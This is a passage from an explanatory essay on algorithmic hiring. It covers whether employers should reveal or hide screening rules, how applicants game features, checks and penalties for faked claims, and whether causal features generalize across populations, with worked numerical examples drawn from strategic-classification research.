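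If C2 really behaves like C3, applicants lose wherever the firm gains, though their combined gain can still be positive. In the C4 example, the firm gains 0.45 per applicant and applicants lose 0.25 on average, so the firm could compensate them, for instance by paying part of the training cost. In the C1 example, the firm gains 0.25 and applicants lose 0.20, so compensating them would leave the firm very little.

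### More than one possible outcome

The hidden rule can lead to more than one equilibrium for the same training costs, and the gain from an announcement depends on which one applies. In C4, the firm could ignore the feature and hire only trained applicants, and high types would then train. Nobody would have a reason to change, and the firm would already earn 0.55 and gain nothing from an announcement. In C1, the outcome from C3 is also possible, where high types and some low types train. The firm would then earn 0.4125 under the hidden rule and lose by giving it up.

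When several outcomes are possible, Wang picks the one that is best for both types of applicant. In C1 and C4, that is the outcome where nobody trains. This is a common way to choose, but thousands of applicants who have never met may not settle on the outcome that suits them best.

An employer can check its own past applications, which, as Wang notes, show how people behave under the hidden rule. If the strongest hires mostly lack the training, the firm may be in C1 or C4. If nearly all of them already have it, announcing the rule would change little. The employer can't use these records to tell C1 and C4 from N1, where nobody would train under any rule and dropping the feature only does harm. To rule out N1, it needs to know whether able people would find the training worthwhile if the job depended on it.

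The choice of causal feature matters for the same reason. Wang points out that a graduate degree costs both types more than a bachelor's degree and probably gives high types a larger advantage. A requirement that costs applicants too little puts the firm in N3, and one that costs them too much puts it in N1.

### Binding the firm to its rule

In another version of the model, the firm publishes its exact hiring probabilities and must stick to them. It can then discourage low types from training by making the reward uncertain. Suppose training costs low types 0.9, as in the C1 example. If the firm promises to hire only 90% of trained applicants, low types gain nothing from training, so they don't train. High types still train because it costs them less. The firm earns 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, compared with 0.35 when it can't commit.

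Applicants do worse than before. High types get 0.40 instead of 0.50, and low types get nothing instead of 0.10. The firm also has to reject at random one in ten of the applicants it knows to be excellent, and it would be tempted to hire them anyway. It is hard to imagine a recruitment manager defending this policy, so the version without commitment is probably the better guide for most employers.

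### When gaming costs something

Many correlational features take some effort to fake. Wang's examples are how fast or at what pitch people speak in an interview. The firm does at least as well from publishing its rule when gaming takes effort as when it takes none. Wang and colleagues count this among the extensions that support their results.

It supports publishing the feature, though, rather than dropping it. If copying the feature costs more than the job pays, nobody copies it, and it still predicts after publication. In N1, a firm that published the feature would earn 0.10, while a firm that dropped it would earn nothing. Where both types can afford training, the firm would earn 0.40 by publishing and 0.35 by dropping. The two policies are equivalent only for features that are about as easy to acquire as glasses.

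Wang's extension also assumes that gaming is at least as hard for low types as for high types. In practice, some people are better at it or have better software. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models applicants who differ in their ability to manipulate what they report. In the model, better manipulators are always at least as likely to be selected as other applicants of equal quality. Publishing a feature of this kind could therefore lead the firm to select for skill at gaming, rather than just making the feature useless, as happens with glasses. The firm would then have a stronger reason to delete the feature than to publish it.

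### People who don't fit either type

Real applicants don't come in two types with one training cost each. Some able people can't afford a course or have no time to take one.

Suppose that in C4, training costs more than the wage for 30% of the high types. Under a causal-only rule, the other 70% train, and the firm earns 0.385 instead of 0.55. If a fifth of the low types can also train for slightly less than the wage, profit falls to 0.345, which is still more than three times what the firm earned with the feature. If no low types train, the gain disappears only when fewer than about 18% of high types can train.

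So the result for the firm doesn't depend much on applicants of the same type all being alike. But the able applicants who can't train go from an 80% chance of a job to none.

### A wage that can move

The model holds the wage fixed. Wang also considers a firm that can lower it within limits, and finds that publishing the rule is still more profitable in the regions where it was with a fixed wage. When the rule is hidden, training is worthwhile for high types only if the wage is high, because the feature already gets most of them hired. Without the feature, a lower wage is enough to make training worthwhile.

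Wang does not consider raising the wage. In the earlier case, where training costs high types 0.22 and the feature is 80% accurate, raising the wage from 1 to 1.11 makes the extra 20 points of certainty worth 0.222, so high types train even though the rule is hidden. The firm earns about 0.50, nearly as much as the 0.55 it would earn by giving up the feature. When training costs high types 0.5, the wage would have to rise to 2.5, which is more than even a trained high type is worth. So an employer whose best applicants are already close to training may be able to get the same effect by paying more, which applicants would much prefer.

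### Other employers

The model's most serious limitation is that it has only one firm. Carnegie Mellon University acknowledges in its summary that the study doesn't address competition.

Suppose a second, equally attractive employer keeps its hidden rule while the first announces that only training counts. A high type still has an 80% chance of a job at the second firm. Training would raise the chance of finding a job somewhere from 80% to 100%, which is worth 0.2, the same as before the announcement. If high types have to decide whether to train before they hear from the second firm, those in C4 still won't. The first firm then has no trained applicants and earns nothing. An employer can expect a reaction only if it accounts for a large share of the jobs its applicants want, or if its competitors make the same change.

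If all the firms change, they will compete for the same trained people. A trained high type is worth 2.1 to any of them. If competition pushed the wage for trained workers up to 1.9, the firm in C4 would earn no more than the 0.10 it started with, although the workers would be much better off.

Employers who all use the same inputs can also end up competing for the same applicants. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms that choose whom to interview from applicants scored by a shared algorithm. When the firms all pursue the same people, some interviews are wasted, and both firms and applicants do better if the firms take this congestion into account. In the paper's example, two firms face applicants with the same score, and each firm favours graduates of a different college. The college name may not indicate who is more productive, but using it this way helps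 the firms avoid choosing the same people. Firms that all dropped such features would lose that benefit.

### Does the training raise output?

In C1, the firm gains only because training makes people better at the job. The model assumes that someone who trains because the firm rewards it learns as much as someone who would have trained anyway. But people who take a course only to get past a screening model may do the minimum.

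Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption in a more general setting in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*. Their applicants have scores on a continuous scale instead of belonging to two types, and raising a score can improve the outcome. They assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same after applicants respond to the rule, so an applicant who raises a score to 70 becomes as likely to succeed as one who started at 70.

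With a single input, the best cut-off provably lies between two others. The lower one is right for applicants who don't react to the rule. The higher one is right for applicants who only fake, because the employer has to raise the cut-off by as much as these applicants can inflate their scores. If applicants also make some real improvement, part of the increase in their scores is deserved, so the cut-off doesn't need to rise as far.

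Shrivastava and colleagues think their assumption suits skills and substantive credentials better than "mere signals". For glasses it would be absurd, since it implies that buying a pair makes someone as productive as the people who already wore them. Shrivastava and colleagues mention work by Góis and others (2026) that instead distinguishes gaming from improvement by causal structure. Training probably has some of the assumed effect, but not all of it. If a firm expects training to add 0.6 to output but those who train only to get the job gain half as much, its profit in C1 is 0.05, less than the 0.10 it earned with the hidden feature.

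Nobody has tested the model on an employer that dropped a signal and told its applicants. The freelance market after ChatGPT comes closest, but clients there turned to reputation, which a newcomer can't acquire by taking a course. Knowing the rule can also affect more than applicants' choices about training. *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of algorithmic evaluation, raises the possibility that openness makes interviews less stressful but also encourages candidates to manage the impression they give.

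## Ways to keep a signal that applicants can fake

An employer can keep an input that applicants can fake by giving it less weight, training the model to account for faking, keeping its hiring rule secret, or checking what applicants claim. The best option depends on how people fake the input and whether they can find out what the employer is looking for.

### Less weight, but not zero

Suppose two people apply for a bookkeeping job and fill in a personality questionnaire at home. One would score 1 point above average and never exaggerates. The other would get an average score by answering honestly, but is good at guessing what employers want to hear, and exaggerates more when the questionnaire counts for more. If the employer gives the score a weight of β, the second applicant adds β points to it. The employer's estimates of the two applicants then differ by

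β × 1 − β × β = β(1 − β).

The gap between the two applicants' scores is widest at a weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1, both score 1 and the employer can't tell them apart, while at 0 the employer ignores the difference between them.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyse a whole population of such applicants. Each person's score is their honest score plus an amount that rises with both the weight and their skill at gaming. The employer wants its estimate to be as close as possible to the honest score. In their main example, honest scores and gaming skill vary equally and have nothing to do with each other. Once the employer has allowed for the average amount of exaggeration, its average squared error is

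(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from paying too little attention to honest differences, and the second is the error from faking.

| Weight on the score | How an employer would arrive at it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It drops the input. | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | It picks the best weight and keeps to it. | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | It retrains the model until the weight stops changing. | 0.32 |
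| 1 | It relies on data from before anyone had a reason to fake. | 1.00 |

In this example, an employer that relies on its old data does no better than one that ignores the questionnaire. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always above zero but below the weight reached by retraining. At 0.68, the employer is making the best use of the scores it receives, so lowering the weight slightly hardly affects how well it uses them. But the lower weight reduces faking, which makes the scores more informative.

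The reduction is modest. If gaming skill is unrelated to honest scores, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight that retraining produces.

Faking destroys information here only because some applicants are better at it than others. If every applicant added 10 points, the employer could subtract 10 from everyone. The advice can also reverse when skill at gaming is worth having. In a sales job, guessing what someone wants to hear may be part of the work. With the numbers above, the employer should give the score more weight than retraining suggests once gaming skill makes up more than about 38% of what it is looking for.

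### The temptation to raise the weight again

At a weight of 0.59, applicants exaggerate less, so the weight that best fits the employer's new data is 0.74. Moving to 0.74 would cut the error from 0.29 to 0.26 if applicants kept behaving the same way, but they would learn of the change and exaggerate more, and the error would rise to 0.37. An employer that retrains its model every year would make this mistake without anyone deciding to break a commitment.

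A small employer also has little reason to reduce the weight. As with dropping a signal, applicants are unlikely to react to one firm among hundreds, so the firm would make worse use of the scores and get nothing in return. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the retrained weight as the likely result of competition. A vendor that screens for many employers is more likely to change how applicants behave.

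Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, shows how such a vendor could also reduce the temptation. In Ball's model, an intermediary combines several inputs into one score, and the decision-maker sees only that score. A hiring manager who can't see the questionnaire result can't give it more weight.

Suppose productivity is the sum of two unrelated qualities that vary equally. The questionnaire measures one, and a supervised test that nobody can fake measures the other. A manager who sees both results will give the questionnaire a weight of 0.68 and the test a weight of 1, for an error of 0.32. If the vendor reports only a combined score, the best weights are 0.62 and 1.08, and the error falls to 0.30, close to the 0.29 that the manager could achieve by committing to a weight of 0.59 on the questionnaire.

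The test gets a weight above 1 so that the manager has no reason to adjust the combined score. If the vendor used weights of 0.59 and 1, an extra point on the combined score would mean about 1.08 extra points of productivity on average. A manager who noticed this would scale every score up by 8%, restoring some of the reward for faking. Ball finds more generally that the best score underweights some inputs to discourage faking and overweights others to stay correct on average.

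Under Ball's assumptions, an employer should reduce an input's weight more if applicants differ more in their ability to fake it, or if its value without faking is more informative. The second condition matters because an informative input would otherwise carry a large reward and attract a lot of faking.

A combined score can protect an input only if the manager doesn't also see it separately. It could work for records of how applicants play a computer game, but a manager who opens the CV can give any claim in it as much weight as they like.

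### Training a model to expect faking

To choose the right weights, an employer needs to know how easily applicants can change each input. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. They built an app modeled on the ones Kenyan lenders use to decide who gets a loan, and it recorded how people used their phones.

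In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behaviour, so the researchers could see how ordinary phone use related to income, intelligence and other characteristics. In other weeks, the app paid people for one behaviour chosen at random, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to game as someone at the 10th.

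The researchers then trained a standard rule, which was built on the assumption that people would go on using their phones as before, and a robust rule, which accounted for how they would react. To predict income, the standard rule subtracted about 0.4 shillings for each outgoing text. The robust rule subtracted only 0.1 and gave no weight to the total number of incoming texts, but it kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to fake.

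Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) in a week if the app guessed, for example, that they were high earners. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two rules, and either published the rule or kept it secret. The table shows the typical gap, across all the characteristics tested, between what the app paid people and what it should have paid if it had known the truth about them.

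| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for faking | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The robust rule therefore costs about 8 cents, or 2%, when nobody fakes, and saves about 51 cents when everyone knows the rule. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be worth using whenever the chance of everyone learning the rule was above roughly one in seven. Compared with keeping the standard rule secret, publishing it increased the error by 23%, and publishing the robust rule instead increased it by 9.3%.

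The benefit was much smaller than the researchers' model had predicted. They expected the published standard rule to have an error of $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. The phone data also explained only about 3% of the variation in income to begin with. People may go to more trouble for a job than for a weekly payment of a few dollars.

An employer would have to estimate for itself how easily people can change each input. Most people apply to a given firm only once, so the employer can't watch them over several weeks. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) show that they could have got similar estimates from one rewarded week per person. An employer could run such a test by paying volunteers to raise their scores.

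The appendix also covers a cheaper method, asking people hypothetical questions about how they would respond to rewards. For income, a robust rule built from those answers had a predicted error of $3.64 when published, compared with $3.59 for one built from the experiment and $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey-based rule was no better than the standard one. A survey may be good enough to identify the inputs that are easiest to fake, but not to set exact weights.

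Many organisations instead use a standard model and retrain it as behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues show that this can fail badly, using a simulation they designed to make gaming harmful. The standard rule's squared error was 0.25 in its training data but rose to about 4,200 once people responded to the rule. Each retrained version looked accurate in its own training data, but after a thousand rounds the rule was still alternating between two sets of weights, both with errors above 1,000. The robust rule had an error of about 7.

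### Keeping the rule secret

Keeping the rules secret protected them well in the Kenyan experiment. When participants knew only which kind of person the app was looking for, only 39% of the measured changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75% when they could see the rule.

Outsiders can sometimes work out a secret rule by testing it. Björkegren and colleagues recount a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, figured out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Job applicants could do something similar by submitting several versions of a CV or comparing notes. If many applicants discover the rule at once, the employer may not notice until the new hires start work.

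Secrecy can backfire even if the current rule never leaks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models applicants who can't see the current rule but know the previous ones and respond to an average of them. Applicants who can't reach an acceptable profile have no reason to change theirs if the rule is published, so the employer sees their real profiles. If the rule is secret, they may change their profiles anyway because they are guessing. The employer then learns less from each mistake, since many different people could have ended up with the same profile.

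In the worst case, keeping the screening rule secret multiplies an employer's mistakes by the number of original profiles that applicants can disguise as the same one, or by a factor that depends on how long applicants remember old rules. If ten kinds of applicant can produce the same CV, the employer could make about ten times as many mistakes. But this result assumes the sequence of applicants that causes the most mistakes. It also assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly even if applicants knew it, which is a demanding assumption for a screening model.

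The Kenyan results are a better guide to what happens on average, but they come from conditions that favour secrecy. The researchers made sure that nobody faced a secret rule after seeing a published one for the same characteristic, so participants had no earlier rule to learn from. Applicants to a large employer may be able to learn from years of other people's experience. Secrecy is therefore most useful for a new input, and an employer that relies on secrecy should also use a robust rule. In the experiment, the robust rule was at least as accurate as the standard one even when both were secret.

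An employer that keeps its rule secret also gives up any gain from applicants who would train if they knew what counted.

### Checking what applicants claim

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, argue that whether people will fake an input depends on how often someone checks it, as well as on how hard it is to fake. In their example, a loan applicant is one point short of approval and can make up the point in several ways:

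- earn a credential, at a cost of 0.6
- earn more income, at a cost of 0.8
- exaggerate income, at a cost of 0.3
- exaggerate savings and other assets, at a cost of 0.2

Approval is worth 1 to the applicant, rejection 0 and getting caught −1. An applicant who gets caught is therefore 2 worse off than one who gets away with it, and the full cost of faking is

cost of faking + chance of detection × 2.

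If the chance of detection is 5%, faking income costs 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and faking assets costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Both cost less than the credential, so the applicant lies about assets. If the chance of detection is 40% and the lender's scoring rule stays the same, the costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead.

The lender doesn't need to check at a rate as high as 40%. Applicants gain nothing by faking a credential once faking it costs as much as getting it, which happens at a 15% chance of detection for income and 20% for assets. The lender has to check both, because if it checked only assets, applicants would exaggerate their income at a cost of 0.3.

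The same arithmetic works for a programming job. A coding test taken at home replaces income, since an applicant can pass it by practising or by having someone else take it. Claims about past work replace assets, and a course whose graduates appear in a public register replaces the credential. With the same costs, the employer could phone the former employers of 20% of applicants and have 15% repeat the test under supervision, provided that these checks always expose a fake. If a reference call exposes only half of the invented jobs, the employer has to make twice as many calls.

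These checks, unlike the weights in the model, work best when applicants know about them. Applicants who underestimate the chance of being checked will fake more, and the employer will have to catch them instead of deterring them.

Some applicants have no honest way to improve in time, since they can't gain five years of experience in a month. Inventing the experience gains them 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, compared with the 0.4 they would save by faking if they could take a course instead. Deterring them takes a 40% chance of detection, and those who are deterred drop out without improving.

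An employer that can check only a few applicants should probably concentrate on those just above the cut-off. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that people near the cut-off prefer faking, which is easier but may fail, to improvement, which is harder but certain to work. They need only a small lie, while someone far below the cut-off may find no lie large enough. If applicants knew that the employer checked only borderline scores, however, they might exaggerate more to score well above the cut-off, so the employer should also check some high scorers.

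### How much checking is too much?

Checks sometimes make an honest applicant look dishonest, for example when a former employer has lost its records or confused two people with the same name.

Suppose 1,000 people apply and all claim five years of experience, but only half have it. As before, inventing the experience costs 0.2, and a 40% chance of detection is enough to deter it. A check always exposes a false claim but wrongly flags one honest applicant in ten.

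| Share of applicants checked | People who still fake | Honest applicants wrongly flagged | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 39% | 500 | about 20 | about 675 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 | 980 |
| Everyone | 0 | 50 | 950 |

Raising the share of applicants checked from 39% to 40% stops all the faking. Checking more than 40% catches nobody, because nobody is still lying, and accuses another 30 honest applicants. If checks were frequent and error-prone enough, and did enough harm to the accused, honest people would stop applying too.

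Real applicants don't all stop faking at the same point, and those with the most to lose stop first. Someone who sends out hundreds of automated applications may lose very little if one employer catches them, and deterring the last few people like this could take more checks than it is worth. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that some remaining fakery doesn't mean the checks have failed.

Applicants respond to the chance of detection multiplied by what they lose if caught, so an employer could replace some checks with harsher penalties. If applicants lost 8 instead of 2 when caught, perhaps because employers shared a blacklist, checking 10% of them would deter as much faking as checking 40% does now. The employer would save money and wrongly flag only 5 honest people instead of 20. But the harm to each of those 5 would be far worse than being turned down for one job. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti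 find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm will choose the harshest penalty allowed and very few checks, while someone concerned with everyone's welfare would check more and punish less.

Without checks, the employer in this example has to accept or reject everyone. Applicants can only say yes or no, so it can't set a higher bar. With a test score, it can often raise the pass mark to allow for faking. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) also supports this response. Checks are therefore most useful for inputs that predict well, are easy to fake and have a maximum that fakers can easily reach.

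All of these results come from mathematical models and simulated applicants. An employer would have to estimate how difficult or expensive faking is for its own applicants and how often its checks make mistakes.

### Interviews as a check on written work

A supervised interview can reveal whether applicants understand the work they submitted. Pal and Park (2026) model researchers who can either study their field in depth or use AI to produce many papers without understanding them, in *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI*. In the model, people who understand their field always pass the interview, and the rest fail with a probability that represents the interview's quality.

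Suppose a job is worth 1, and the extra effort of studying in depth reduces that value by 0.3 for the most able applicants. The interview then has to catch at least 30% of the people who don't understand their work, or even the most able will do better by relying on AI. If it catches 80%, and equal numbers of able applicants study and weaker applicants rely on AI, then five out of six people who have many papers and pass the interview understand their field.

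Even a good interview may not make people study. If recruiters believe that nobody has studied, they will assume that everyone who passes bluffed and got lucky, and they will hire no one. Applicants then have no reason to study, and the belief proves correct. Recruiters who want people to prepare have to make it clear that passing can lead to a job. The interview also makes no difference if recruiters value a long list of papers enough to hire on that alone.

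### When there is no lie to detect

Checks can expose false claims, but they can't help with an input that applicants can acquire for real. Someone who installs a new browser or buys non-prescription glasses to impress an employer really does have them. The employer could ask for evidence that the applicant had them before the job was advertised, but that only works until people start preparing earlier. For inputs like these, the employer has to rely on keeping the input secret or giving it less weight, and less weight won't help if the input is as easy to copy as glasses.

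## Testing whether predictive signals hold in a new population

An input can stop predicting performance even if no applicant fakes it. An employer might train a screening model on staff in one city and use it in another, or keep using it for years while the applicants change. A population shift is a difference between the people a model was trained on and the people it is used on. People who favour causal-only rules often argue that causal inputs lose less predictive power after such shifts. The largest test of that argument found no sign that they do, although none of its data came from hiring.

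### Why causal inputs might be more stable

The argument is that causes work much the same way everywhere, while correlations depend on local circumstances. If a forklift course makes people better drivers in Leeds, it probably does so in Lyon too. But glasses may be more common among productive people in Leeds only because of who lives there, so the correlation may not hold in Lyon.

Theorists have proved a version of this claim, and *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) sets out its conditions. The inputs must include every direct cause of the outcome, and those causes must produce the outcome in the same way in both populations. The inputs may change by any amount. Under these conditions, no rule has a smaller worst-case error than the causal one across the populations such changes could produce.

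A feature that would lose money in the worst case can still be worth using when the population changes only mildly. In the earlier example, a firm earned 0.10 per applicant by hiring people with a feature that 80% of high types and 20% of low types had. If the figures in a new city are 70% and 30%, the firm still earns 0.025, while without the feature it would hire nobody and earn nothing. If the figures are reversed, to 20% and 80%, it loses 0.35. An employer that must guard against the worst case should drop the feature, but one that expects a mild change should keep it. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, using all the inputs gave the best predictions unless the shift was large and affected only the consequences of the outcome.

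Hiring almost never meets the condition that the inputs include every cause, because the employer can't observe an applicant's type.

Causes don't always have the same effect, either. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. A sales course could likewise help staff in one market but not in another.

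### Sixteen tests

Nastl and Hardt tested the claim on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on one population and tested them on another. One task was to predict whether employed Americans earned at least $56,000, with New England as the new population. Another was to predict unemployment, with people who had no high-school diploma as the new population.

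They sorted the inputs by reading research on each outcome. They counted an input as causal if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the outcome was unlikely to affect it. They counted it as arguably causal if the effect was plausible but uncertain, or could run both ways. The arguably causal set also includes the causal inputs. The table shows the results for the two tasks closest to employment.

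| Task | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Inputs that counted as causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | Age, sex, race and place of birth |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | The same four, plus ancestry, nativity and five measures of disability |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. In all 16 tasks, the models with all the inputs were at least as accurate as the causal models, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new population. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models when tested on the new population. The causal models lost less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and they did so by predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

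In seven of the 16 tasks, causal models did little more than make the same prediction for everybody. Such a model can look stable because it has learned almost nothing that could fail in a new population. An employer should therefore check a rule's accuracy in the new population as well as how much accuracy it has lost.

In all five tasks that included consequences of the outcome, adding even these to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the new population. One example is the number of hours someone had worked, which was an input in the unemployment task. On their own, these inputs were no better than always predicting the more common outcome, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new population.

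### How much accuracy was at stake?

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeats the comparison on some of the same tasks and reports average accuracies. The table shows its results for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

| Inputs | Accuracy in old populations | Accuracy in new populations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.2% | 69.9% | 11.3 points |
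| Arguably causal | 84.8% | 76.7% | 8.1 points |
| All | 85.2% | 77.0% | 8.2 points |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from adding the arguably causal inputs. The remaining inputs, which are either consequences of the outcome or merely correlated with it, add only 0.3 points in the new populations. With three of the five methods Reddy and colleagues tried, the arguably causal inputs alone did slightly better in the new populations than all the inputs together. These results are a strong reason to reject a very strict causal-only rule, but only a weak reason to keep every correlated input.

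Reddy and colleagues also report separate accuracies for income and unemployment, but don't state which inputs the models used. An ordinary neural network predicted income correctly for 82.9% of people in the old regions and 81.5% in New England, and unemployment for 97.3% and 96.0%. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for relationships that hold in every training population, scored 67.9% and 60.2% for income, and 96.6% and 94.8% for unemployment. Its results were identical in every run, which suggests that it was giving everyone the same prediction. If so, a model that used no information about individuals would score within about a point of the neural network on unemployment, so accuracy is a poor way to compare models on that task.

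### The exception, and the search for causes by software

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether they had misclassified some inputs. They removed causal inputs one at a time, and for 14 of the tasks they tried 500 random selections of inputs. Almost nothing beat using all the inputs. The exception was the task based on ASSISTments, an online learning tool, which was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly on the first attempt. Models did better at new schools without the input for which skill the question tested.

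That exception doesn't support causal-only rules, because the skill being tested clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right. The input may have done harm because the mix of skills differed a lot between the old and new schools. A causal input can still make predictions worse when the training data contains too few examples of the values that appear later.

Software that searches for causes did no better than human judgement. One well-known algorithm found causes in only four of 14 tasks, and two others found them in one task each. The first algorithm listed the amount a person had recently worked among the causes of unemployment, though it is obviously a consequence. A newer program, which Nastl and Hardt could run only on a small sample, identified only one cause of unemployment, being born in South Dakota.

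### What the tests leave out

None of the 16 tasks measures job performance. Nobody in the data had any reason to change their answers to influence a model's prediction, so the results don't show whether applicants will copy an input once employers reward it.

Income and unemployment also depend partly on employers' decisions. Nastl and Hardt count sex and race as causes of income because discrimination affects pay. They treat education as only arguably causal, because people with more money can afford more of it. A causal-only model of income would therefore use age, sex, race and place of birth, and leave out education and occupation. A sensible employer would not want such a rule, and discrimination law would forbid most of it.

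An employer who considers training, experience and work samples but ignores whether applicants wear glasses comes closer to using the arguably causal inputs. In Reddy and colleagues' results, restricting inputs this way reduced accuracy very little. The loss could be larger in hiring, where good measures of ability are harder to get than census facts.

### How a non-causal input can help in a new place

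Reddy and colleagues think hidden causes explain why the extra inputs help. A hidden cause affects both the inputs and the outcome but is missing from the data. If it becomes more or less common, the relationship between a causal input and the outcome can change too.

Suppose staff at a city insurance office average 30 hours of training and settle 40 claims a day, because city claims are more complicated. Staff at a rural office average 10 hours and settle 60. Within each office, ten more hours of training adds five claims a day. But if training varies little within each office, a model fitted to both offices with training as its only input will give training a negative effect on speed. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adding the office's postcode to the model would correct the mistake, even though the postcode itself doesn't affect how fast people work.

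In hiring, the hidden cause is the applicant's type. Suppose half the applicants in the old city are high types, but only a fifth in the new one. In both cities, 60% of high types and 40% of low types have completed a course, and 80% of high types and 20% of low types have a correlational feature. The two inputs are unrelated among people of the same type. A model trained in the old city on the course alone will estimate that 60% of applicants who completed it are high types. The true figure in the new city is about 27%. A model that also uses the feature will give these applicants an average estimate of about 49%, which is still too high but closer. The average is lower because fewer of them have the feature than in the old city.

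This works only if the feature has the same connection to type in both cities. Reddy and colleagues found that extra inputs of this kind improved predictions in simulations, but the simulations kept that connection fixed. If people in the new city wear glasses for different reasons, including glasses as an input could make the estimates worse.

Their more general result is an equation:

information in the prediction = information the inputs give about the outcome within each population − information the prediction leaves unused.

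They conclude that a model should learn how inputs and outcomes are related in each population, instead of looking only for relationships that hold everywhere. However, the proof doesn't work in general. It relies on two inequalities about how much more the inputs reveal about someone's population once the outcome is known. One requires this quantity to be at least zero and the other at most zero, so both hold only when it is zero.

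Reddy and colleagues' measurements also have a problem. They estimated how much the relationship between inputs and outcome changes between populations in eight datasets, and took the changes as a sign of hidden causes. Seven of the eight estimates are around 2, but this measure can't exceed 1 when the outcome is yes or no. The example of the two cities shows how hidden causes could produce Nastl and Hardt's results, and that explanation is still plausible, but Reddy and colleagues haven't shown that it is correct.

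### Using causes as a guide instead of a filter

An employer doesn't have to choose between ignoring causes and discarding everything else. Malarkkan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *CAFE*, describe software that builds new inputs by combining existing ones, for example by dividing one by another. It first estimates which inputs are direct causes of the outcome, which are indirect causes and which are neither. It then tries out combinations and gives each one credit. Apart from adjustments for variety and complexity,

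credit = improvement in predictions × (1 + α × causal score),

where α is between 0 and 1 and the causal score is higher for combinations built from likely causes. In a hiring model, a new input based on training would therefore get more credit than one based on glasses that improved predictions equally. But the software could still use glasses if they improved predictions enough.

Malarkkan and colleagues report significant improvements over the best competing system on 14 of 15 datasets. In the best case, performance fell only a quarter as much when populations shifted as it did in a similar system without causal guidance. The main analysis assumes that there are no hidden causes. Still, when the list of causes may be wrong, using it to guide a model is safer than using it to exclude inputs. Software that wrongly identified birth in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment would do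 limited damage if it could also use the other inputs.

The benchmarks may also be unfair to causal methods. The proof concerns the worst population that could arise, but each of Nastl and Hardt's tasks has only one new population or group of populations, and the shift may be mild. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) introduced a causal method that was competitive with its rivals on average and beat all of them in the worst population. The paper also calls for more real datasets that show worst-case behaviour. Nastl and Hardt agree that other datasets might favour causal methods, but they think supporters of those methods should produce them.

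In one set of medical records, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A model trained on these records would wrongly predict that patients with asthma could safely stay at home. An employer could make the same mistake with referrals. If referred staff do well only because managers give them mentors, referrals won't predict performance in an office without mentors.

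In the other case, models trained on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital changed its computer system in 2008, but stayed surprisingly accurate when researchers grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. A screening model could similarly fail when an employer changes its application form. A model that uses "years of managing staff" should stay more accurate than one that uses the contents of a particular box.

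### When applicants cause the shift

Applicants can also change the population by responding to the rule, as they did in the model of training and glasses. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows when a causal rule can classify every applicant correctly after they respond.

Suppose able people need 20 hours of training to do a job well and less able people need 60. Between 20 and 60 hours, whether someone can do the job depends on ability, which the employer can't see. Góis and colleagues call this range the ambiguous region. The employer can avoid it by hiring only people with at least 60 hours. If every applicant is willing to do up to 40 more hours to get the job, everyone who starts with 20 or more will reach 60 and be able to do the work. The employer will correctly reject those who start with fewer.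 If applicants are willing to train even longer, more of them will qualify, and the employer will still make no mistakes.

If the employer also rewards glasses, some applicants will buy a pair instead of training. The employer will then hire people who can't do the job.

The proof requires several things:

- Causal inputs and hidden factors together fully determine the outcome, with no luck involved.
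- More of a causal input never makes anyone worse at the job, and small changes in it don't cause sudden jumps in ability.
- Everyone in the ambiguous region can get out of it with a limited amount of effort, whatever their hidden ability.
- Applicants are willing to make that much effort, and the cost depends only on how far they change their inputs.

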